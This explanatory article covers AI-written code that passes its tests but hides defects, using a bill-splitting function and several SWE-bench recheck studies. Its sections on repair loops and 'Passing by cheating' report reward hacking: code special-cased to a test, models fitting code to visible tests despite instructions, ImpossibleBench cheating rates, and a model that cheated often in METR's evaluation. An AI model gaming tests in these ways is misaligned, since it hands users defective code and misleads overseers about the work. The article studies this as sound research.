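# AI-Written Code That Passes Its Tests but Hides Defects

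## How software is checked, and how a defect gets through

AI-written code is code written mainly by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model may suggest single lines while a programmer types or write a whole change at once. At some software companies, these models now write most new code. The companies accept it much as they accept code from people, after the program passes a set of automated tests and a colleague looks over the change and sees nothing wrong.

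Neither step proves that the code is right. A fault that gets past both is a hidden defect, and it can stay in the software for years before a customer, an attacker or another programmer finds it. Programmers produced hidden defects long before language models existed. The open questions are how often AI-written code contains them, and how well people can still find them now that AI writes so much of the code.

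### From a change to a release

For example, a team that runs an app for sharing restaurant bills might want to add a button that divides a bill equally. The team keeps the program's code in a repository, a shared store that also records every edit. Before users see any change, a programmer makes a private copy of the code and edits it, or gives the job to a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work with little human input.

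The author of the change then runs the tests. A test is a short program that runs one piece of the code on one chosen input and compares the result with an answer somebody wrote down beforehand. If the two match, the test passes. The test suite is the full set of automated checks that a change must pass before the team accepts it, and in a large project it may contain many thousands of tests. Many teams also use static analysis, which automatically inspects the source code for known fault patterns without running it.

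The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the edited lines to the shared copy. It shows the old and new lines side by side, with a description of the change's purpose. Another programmer reviews it. In open-source projects, the reviewer is often a maintainer, a person responsible for accepting changes and keeping the software working. A good reviewer knows what the change is for, which no test suite contains, and can therefore notice a case nobody considered, a test that checks the wrong thing, or new code that duplicates an existing function. The reviewer can send the change back with comments for the author to revise and resubmit, or approve it without comment, which leaves no record of how closely anyone read the code.

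After approval, the team merges the change into the copy of the code that everyone else builds on. At the next release, the company builds the program from that copy and puts it on its servers or customers' phones. If something then goes visibly wrong, the team can go back to the earlier version. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* explains that Google's engineers call a submitted change a changelist and its reversal a rollback. Pichai told an interviewer that in the four weeks after Google gave its engineers Argon, its newest AI system, they submitted 30% more changelists and rolled back a third fewer. Mint cautions that these numbers do not isolate the effect of AI or show that the gain will last. The rollback figure also includes only faults that somebody noticed and thought worth reversing, so it misses defects that nobody has noticed.

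### A function that loses a cent

The bill-sharing button needs a function, a named piece of code that takes some inputs and returns a result. This one takes an amount in cents and a number of people, `n`, and returns a list of what each person owes. In the programming language Python it can be very short:

```python
def split(cents, n):
    return [cents // n] * n
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so `100 // 4` is 25 and `100 // 3` is 33. The square brackets and the final `* n` make a list with `n` copies of that number. The author also supplies two tests:

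```python
assert split(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]
assert split(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
```

Both tests pass. The function splits a dollar among four people into 25 cents each, and 90 cents among three into 30 cents each. But it splits a dollar among three into 33, 33 and 33 cents, which adds up to 99, so the restaurant is one cent short.

The arithmetic shows how far the fault reaches. Dividing an amount by `n` gives a whole-number quotient `q` and a remainder `r`, where `r` lies between 0 and `n − 1`:

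amount = n × q + r

The function collects `n × q`, so it loses `r` cents every time. It is right only when `n` divides the amount exactly, and it passes both tests in its suite because they use such amounts. People tend to pick these numbers for tests because they can work out the expected answer in their heads. Bills from one cent to 1,000 dollars and groups of one to twenty people give two million possible inputs, and the function returns a wrong total for about 82% of them.

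A correct version hands out the leftover cents one at a time:

```python
def split(cents, n):
    q, r = divmod(cents, n)
    return [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

Here `divmod` returns both the quotient and the remainder. The first `r` people pay one cent more than the others, so a dollar split among three becomes 34, 33 and 33. This version passes the same two tests as the wrong one, so a team cannot use them to tell which function is right, and an agent that writes code to pass them has no reason to prefer the right one. A tool that generates many inputs and checks that the shares add up to the bill would expose the lost cent almost at once, if somebody thought to state that rule.

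With either version, the team still has to decide who should pay the extra cent. The second function always charges the people at the head of the list, which may be what the team wants, or it may want the person who ordered to pay. Testing cannot make that decision, so this is one of the places where a reviewer who knows the product is useful.

### Four things that a passing solution can hide

A passing solution is code that passes the tests used to accept it, whether or not it is correct. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, writes in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests* that code can pass the tests its author had and still fall short of being "correct, secure, maintainable, well-architected software". The bill-sharing function is small enough to show each kind of shortfall.

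The lost cent is plain wrong behaviour. The program does something other than what its users need, even when nobody attacks it.

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the app handles refunds by passing a negative amount to the first version of `split`. Python's whole-number division rounds down, so −100 cents divided among three gives −34 each, or −102 in all. Three friends who pay a one-dollar bill and then cancel it have paid 99 cents and get back 102, a gain of three cents. A script that repeats this a million times takes 30,000 dollars. The same single line of code as before causes this, and it is a vulnerability because an outsider can choose the input and profit from the result.

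A fragile design works only as long as some condition elsewhere holds. Both versions of the function divide by `n`, so they crash if `n` is zero. Today the app's only screen doesn't let users create an empty group, so the crash never happens. But if another programmer later adds a way to import groups from a calendar, and one of those groups is empty, the app will fail in code that the programmer didn't change.

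Technical debt refers to design and code quality problems that make later changes slower or riskier. For example, an agent might write the splitting code separately for bills, refunds and monthly statements, where one shared function would do. All three copies run, but when a customer complains about a missing cent, a programmer corrects one copy and the other two stay wrong. The chief architect of an open-source messaging application, commenting under Marcus's post, wrote that the coding tools he had tried duplicated code far too readily without correction. He also wrote that with constant correction he could get them to produce code he was happy to maintain, at two or three times his former output. This is one experienced developer's account of his own work, and he said the result depended on his checking nearly every proposal.

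The categories overlap, and a fragile design is often a form of debt, but they are worth separating because different checks catch them. A test can reveal the lost cent or the refund trick if somebody thinks of the right input. An ordinary test won't fail just because the same code exists in three places. A team depends on a reviewer, or on a tool that measures code structure, to catch that duplication.

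### How much code AI now writes

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that on 22 April 2026 Sundar Pichai said AI generated 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous autumn. By October, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, he had called the number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch.

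OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, and added that "it's hard to know what percent is not" (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, 2026). Given that qualification, his spoken estimate is best read as meaning most of the code.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution. It could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and the percentage can vary greatly depending on which is counted. If an agent makes nine changes of ten lines each and a person makes one change of 910 lines,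 the agent has written 90% of the changes but 9% of the lines. The prospectus also does not make clear how much of the generated code goes into use without human editing.

All three companies reported their own figures and counted differently, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, and Infobae traces the 90% figure to the company's internal records. The companies also sell the tools whose use they are describing. The share of code written with AI is probably lower at other firms, though nobody has measured it across the industry. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes warns against comparing that number with Google's, since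 "significantly assisted" includes code that a person mostly wrote.

A high share of AI-written code does not mean that the agents work unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents affect the company's own research, estimates that agents completed without human intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 25% for writing the software that serves trained models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the report also states that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

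### Two senses of "cannot review"

Engineers at these companies increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in the three months to the end of September 2026, the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times the average for 2024. If engineers were to read all of this code, each would have to read, on average, more than 45 times as much as in 2024.

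When people say that they cannot review AI-written code, they often mean that there is too much of it. Any given line might be easy to judge, but nobody gets to it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that AI developers make their staff explain their work to independent auditors, without AI help, before development continues. Their main reason is that they expect the quantity of output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. They cite a remark by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam that he now barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code only a generation or so of models earlier. These individual statements do not establish how common it is for developers to leave code unread.

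The other meaning is that a person reads the code and still does not see the fault. The single line `[cents // n] * n` looks like a correct way to divide a bill, and a tired reviewer who sees two passing tests could easily approve it. The refund trick is even harder to spot because half of it is in another file, where a different programmer decided to represent refunds as negative amounts. Each file looks reasonable alone. Both faults are obvious once somebody points them out. Code that even an expert could not follow after an explanation would be a more extreme case of the same difficulty.

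Adding reviewers, or making fewer and smaller changes, helps a team with a review backlog. These steps do much less for a fault that a careful reader misses. Catching that kind of fault takes better tests or someone who knows the rest of the program.

In practice the first problem contributes to the second. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviews its own product now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review in a single night, a pace human reviewers could hardly match, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This may work if other controls are good enough. But only a reviewer who knows both files can spot a fault like the refund trick, and a team whose members each know less of the program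 has fewer such reviewers.

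## Why passing tests can say little about correctness

The bill-sharing function passes both of its tests but returns a wrong total for about 82% of its inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can try only a sample, which may miss a whole class of inputs that the circuit multiplies incorrectly.

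Dijkstra limited this claim to mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, judging them only by their inputs and outputs. Someone who reads a program's code and reasons about how the parts fit together can establish more. He also pointed out that large programs need very reliable parts. If each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A program with a thousand parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct has about a 37% chance of being correct.

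### The rule of three

Statistics can put a number on what a run of passes is worth. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs that its users give it, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

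After 1,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, by a statistical rule called the rule of three. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million random tests without a failure.

The rule applies only to random inputs, and programmers mostly choose theirs by hand. Two random bills would have had about a 97% chance of exposing the lost cent, while the two hand-picked ones could not have exposed it. A good tester can also do better than random by deliberately testing edge cases. Either way, the 0.3% bound does not apply to a suite of 1,000 handwritten tests.

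The bound also covers only ordinary use, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If one request in a billion triggers a fault, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly.

### Repairing until the tests pass

So far, this section has treated tests only as a way to measure code. A coding agent also uses them to decide what to change next. The illustrative numbers below show why this matters.

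An agent writes 100 changes, of which 20 are defective. The tests catch 18 of the 20 and never reject a correct change. If the team discards those 18, it accepts the other 82, of which 2 (2.4%) are defective.

Now suppose the agent instead repairs all 18 failing changes until they pass, but half of the repairs satisfy the test without fixing the defect. The team gains nine correct changes and nine with hidden defects. Including the two defective changes that the tests missed at the start, 11 of the 100 accepted changes are defective, though all 100 pass their tests.

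The share of defects among passing changes rises to 11% because the agent aims its repairs at the test, not because it tries again. Suppose the agent instead deletes each failed change and starts afresh, without knowing which test failed. Each new attempt has the same odds as the first: 80% correct, 2% wrong but passing, 18% caught. Among the attempts that pass, 2 in 82 are wrong, however many rounds it takes, so the share stays at 2.4%. Repair raises the share whenever repaired changes are wrong more often than changes that passed the first time. In this example, the share rises if even one of the 18 repairs passes the test without fixing the defect.

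The result for fresh attempts assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let several language models make up to 200 independent attempts at short programming problems. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of wrong solutions among those that passed. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so the later attempts went to problems they were likely to get wrong. In an extreme version of the example, the agent always succeeds on 80 tasks and cannot do the other 20 at all. Each wrong attempt has a one in ten chance of passing the tests, so if the agent keeps trying, it eventually passes on all 20, and 20% of the accepted changes are defective. Blind retrying is then worse than repair. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that if a wrong solution does four times as much harm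 as a correct one does good, the best policy for the four Llama and Code Llama models they examined was to stop within five attempts, even if attempts were free.

The assumption that half of the repairs are hollow can be compared with results from *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports on such a repair loop, run on real bug reports from Python projects with tests that a model had written from each report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 22 failing patches to pass, but 14 of them failed hidden tests taken from the projects' own fixes. Of the 229 patches that had passed without repair, 50 failed the hidden tests. The higher failure rate among repaired patches fits the argument, but the sample of 22 is small and the model is old by now. The repaired patches also came from reports on which the model had already failed once, so some of the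 difference probably reflects harder bugs.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Test results are informative when the code's author was trying to do the task, because the mistakes then fall in all sorts of places and the tests catch some share of them. If the author was trying to pass the tests instead, the mistakes that survive are in behavior the tests don't cover, and the share caught before is no longer a guide to how many remain.

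Say a customer complains about the missing cent. The team adds a third test, which expects a dollar split among three to give 34, 33 and 33, and asks an agent to make it pass. This does the job:

```python
def split(cents, n):
    if (cents, n) == (100, 3):
        return [34, 33, 33]
    return [cents // n] * n
```

All three tests now pass, but the function is correct for only one more input than before. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task.

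A reviewer would spot that special case at once. A more plausible repair adds one cent to the first person's share whenever the division leaves a remainder. This works when the remainder is one cent, but the total is still short when the remainder is two cents or more, which happens for about 69% of the two million possible inputs. An author could make this mistake without intending to cheat, by stopping as soon as the tests passed.

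Telling a model to ignore the tests may not prevent this. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models that could see a test suite often fitted their code to it even when explicitly told not to use it. The problem can also start in training, where developers often reward solutions that pass tests. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests. In that case, even a model's first attempt may be partly fitted to the kind of test it is likely to face, and the 2.4% in the example would be too low.

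### Who supplies the right answers

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's claim has an exception for functions with few enough inputs to test them all. The bill-sharing function is one of these, since a computer could run all two million cases in seconds. But someone would have to supply the correct answer for each case. In testing, whatever supplies the correct answers is called an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the test oracle problem.

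A language model that writes tests also needs a source for its expected answers. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) examined how much that source matters. They wrote eight small tasks, one of them about splitting money, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 48 programs from short requests that left some rules unstated. Thirty were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and a repair loop used the test failures to fix the programs.

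When the tester had only the short request and an instruction to try invalid inputs and edge cases, its tests caught 18 of the 30 faulty programs, and the loop fully repaired 11. When it also had the full specification as a list of rules, its tests caught all 30, and the loop repaired all of them. A program counted as correct if it passed a test suite that no model saw.

Some of the damage came from tests that expected wrong answers. In a later set of tasks, the tester without the rules expected a duration to read "1h 0m 0s" where the specification called for "1h", and the loop changed the code to match the wrong answer. Even a genuine attempt to fix the code introduces a defect when the test is wrong. The specification also has to be complete. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed its rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty programs.

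The tasks deliberately had unstated rules, so these figures don't give the rate for ordinary work. On eight tasks with complete descriptions, where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid submissions.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

An agent asked for a feature often writes the code first and then the tests, in the same session. A misreading of the task can then carry over from the code into the tests. For example, a model testing the first version of `split` might calculate that `100 // 3` is 33 and write a test that expects 33, 33 and 33. That test passes and records the lost cent as intended behavior.

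Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many fewer faults models' tests detect when the models write the code first. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for three standard sets of programming tasks, and kept the hardest fault to expose for each task. Each model then wrote tests both in a conversation where it had just written the faulty program and in a new one with only the task description. The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written from the description alone. All five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse after seeing the code.

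Common measures of test quality would not have revealed the difference. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was above 95% for every model in both conditions. The tests mostly ran the faulty lines, and Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the problem lay in the expected answers. Giving the model the task description along with the code improved results by only about two percentage points on average, and asking it to reason step by step did not eliminate the difference.

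The better tests missed 75% of the faults. The experiment varied whether the tester saw the code, and each model tested in both conditions, so it doesn't show how many of those misses came from a model misreading the same description twice. A second model might read the description differently, or make the same mistake because it learned from similar data. The detection rates were also low partly because the experiment used faults that were hard to detect.

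An earlier experiment with older models supports this. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), tests found 7.1% of bugs from real projects when models were shown incorrect code before writing them, compared with 13.5% when models were shown correct code. But the same work suggests that incorrect code did less harm when the models had written it themselves, which is evidence against models being especially likely to miss their own mistakes. Most of the harm may come from seeing any incorrect program before writing the tests.

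### A suite that the author cannot see

A good answer to these problems is to keep a broad set of tests where the code's author can neither read nor edit them. An agent can't write a special case for an input it doesn't know about or weaken a test it can't reach. If the team runs these tests once, at the end, passing them is nearly as strong evidence of correctness as it would be for code written without any tests in mind. The hidden suite in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment exposed the incomplete repairs in this way.

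Hiding the test achieves less on its own. Ahmed and colleagues also ran their loop with the test hidden, so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned only whether its patch had passed. Of the 14 patches that passed under this condition, 8 failed the projects' own tests, which is not clearly better than the 14 of 22 that failed when the test was visible. Their loop used a narrow test for each bug report, and hiding the test doesn't make it check more behavior. The loop could also run the test up to 15 times, and the model could learn something about the test from each result. Using fresh inputs for each run would help limit this, provided a reliable oracle exists for them.

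Suppose a broader test suite catches 19 of the 20 defective changes in the example instead of 18. If the team discards the changes that fail, the share of accepted changes that are defective halves, from 2.4% to 1.2%. If the agent repairs them instead, and half the repairs still pass the tests without fixing the defect, the share only falls from 11% to 10.5%. When failures are repaired, a broader suite helps much only if it also makes these false repairs rarer. It probably does, because writing a special case for one test is easy, but writing special cases for a thousand varied inputs takes more work than the real fix. Experiments would have to show how quickly the share of false repairs falls as the suite grows.

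### What the argument takes for granted

Dijkstra's arithmetic alone shows that the tests of almost any real program are incomplete. The rest of the argument depends on three rates that must be measured: how often first drafts are defective, how many of the defects the tests catch, and how often a repair passes the test without fixing the fault. The 11% figure depends on all three, and would fall to 3.8% if only one repair in ten passed the test without fixing the fault.

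The argument also applies to human programmers, who have always edited code until the tests passed, sometimes without fixing the fault. AI-written code would be worse for this reason only if agents made such repairs more often than people do, or made so many more repairs overall that the number of faulty ones grew. None of these experiments had people repair the same faults for comparison.

Finally, the example leaves out code review. A reviewer will probably reject the repair to `split` that adds a special case for a dollar and three people, but may well accept the one that adds a single cent.

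## Benchmark solutions that passed and were checked again

Researchers can estimate how often passing code is wrong by more closely rechecking solutions that passed a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring that AI companies use to compare models. EvalPlus (2023) was an early recheck of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, EvalPlus generated many extra inputs for each exercise and took the right answers from a reference solution. The larger test suites exposed failures that the original tests had missed. Later studies did the same for whole software projects, mostly using the SWE-bench benchmark.

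### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to that code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two groups of tests that the grader runs. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch hasn't broken something else. For the bill-sharing function, a test that expects 34, 33 and 33 cents would be fail-to-pass, and the test that splits a dollar among four would be pass-to-pass. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every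 test in both groups.

The new tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. Its author wrote them to check that change, so they may not reliably assess a different fix. In 2024, OpenAI had professional developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The remaining 500 form SWE-bench Verified, which most of the rechecks use.

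### Comparing two patches by their behavior

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, March 2025) rechecked 877 passing patches from three coding agents. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so the first check was to run all of each project's test files. This showed that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) had broken something. A real project would usually run its whole suite before merging, so a team would probably catch these faults.

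Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to look for faults that the whole test suite misses. It uses differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. One version is the human fix, so nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand. PatchDiff first runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the edited code. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. Finally, it runs each candidate test 20 times per patch and drops those with inconsistent results.

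One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, creating a point with whole-number coordinates failed with an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, while the human fix repaired the check. PatchDiff generated a test that turned the setting off and tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The human version correctly rejected the point, but the agent's version accepted it.

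PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed every developer test. A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify what the program should do where the behavior differed. Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else.

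From this sample they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were certainly wrong, or about 31% if every undecided patch was wrong too. For a team that runs its full test suite, the relevant patches are the 809 that passed every developer test. The same sample implies that about 4% of those were certainly wrong, or 25% if every undecided patch was wrong. The 4% figure is based on only 11 patches and leaves out any fault that PatchDiff's tests did not expose.

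*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an older manual check with a similar result. Of 251 patches written by an agent running GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests.

### Rechecking with stronger tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rechecked a much larger set, the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for code around each change that the existing tests didn't run. They also had it write deliberately faulty patches, and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. With the added tests, 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place.

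In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. These patches fail if the password is stored as a number.

It is hard to say how many of the 2,184 rejected patches were wrong. A model that can see the human fix while writing tests can end up testing incidental details of that fix. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks where this had happened, and revised or removed those tests. If those tasks are excluded, 1,683 patches fail, or 15.2% of the total. Wu and colleagues point out that the figure of 53 is the number of tasks with bad tests and does not measure the share of correct patches that the new suites reject.

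The number of faults found also depends heavily on the tool used for the recheck. UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, rejected 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. A low rate of detected faults may therefore reflect a weak recheck more than good code.

Yu and colleagues did the same with 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

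Automatically written tests still often fail to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) has a model write tests for an issue, then runs them on many correct and incorrect patches for that issue. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the human fix for 59% of 619 tasks. Its tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of tasks. Patches counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's own tests, so some of those labels may be wrong.

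### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it works. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

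METR did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from a model. It asked them to review as they normally would, and either accept each change or send it back. It also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

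On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers rejected roughly half of the passing pull requests, but on these averages the share is closer to 40% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

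The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project has higher standards or the reviewer was unusually strict.

These figures include patches that maintainers rejected for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions, so they are not defect rates. Other rejected patches damaged unrelated code, or failed at the core task because they didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, and these rejections show wrong behavior that the tests missed. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet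 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in this area.

METR says its results do not show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a pull request after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers reviewed old versions of their projects without the usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

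Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was the newest model in the study. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, says AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap can close quickly. The study itself gives little evidence on whether this gap is closing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release.

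METR's smaller *Research Update*, from August 2025, shows in more detail what the passing patches lacked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the attempts, including 4 that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. None of these four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not correctly do what the task asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks.

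### Passing by cheating

Some passing solutions come from reward hacking. To measure how often models cheat, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used benchmark tests altered to contradict the written task. Models were told to follow the written task when the two conflicted, so they could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in one version of the experiment and 54% in another. It passed 2.9% of the altered short exercises from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

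Every task in the experiment was impossible, and the models could read and edit the tests, so these rates don't show how often models cheat in everyday work. The rates also depend heavily on the setup. On another set of altered exercises, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version where GPT-5 had cheated 54% of the time, letting it hand a faulty task back to a person cut the rate to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so this kind of cheating is a bigger concern for teams whose agents can see the test suite.

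Cheating can also make a model's ability very hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its usual rule, which counts every cheating attempt as a failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

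METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The usual rule can underestimate a model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly, while counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a patch that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior that the description never mentioned. OpenAI had picked tasks that models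 tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks.

In one benchmark task, the issue asks that a diagram tool show the type of each value. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that correctly adds the feature but gives the function any other name fails.

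A model may still pass such a task if it saw the original fix during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

These flaws could also affect METR's result. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. It checked some of these patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. Correcting for this made little difference, but the sample was not random. If valid fixes fail the tests more often than they did in this sample, the true gap between test scores and merge rates is smaller than 24.2 points.

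OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro in February but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), with a researcher making the final decision. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

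Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% in it. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI looked closely only at tasks that the filter had flagged, and Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified.

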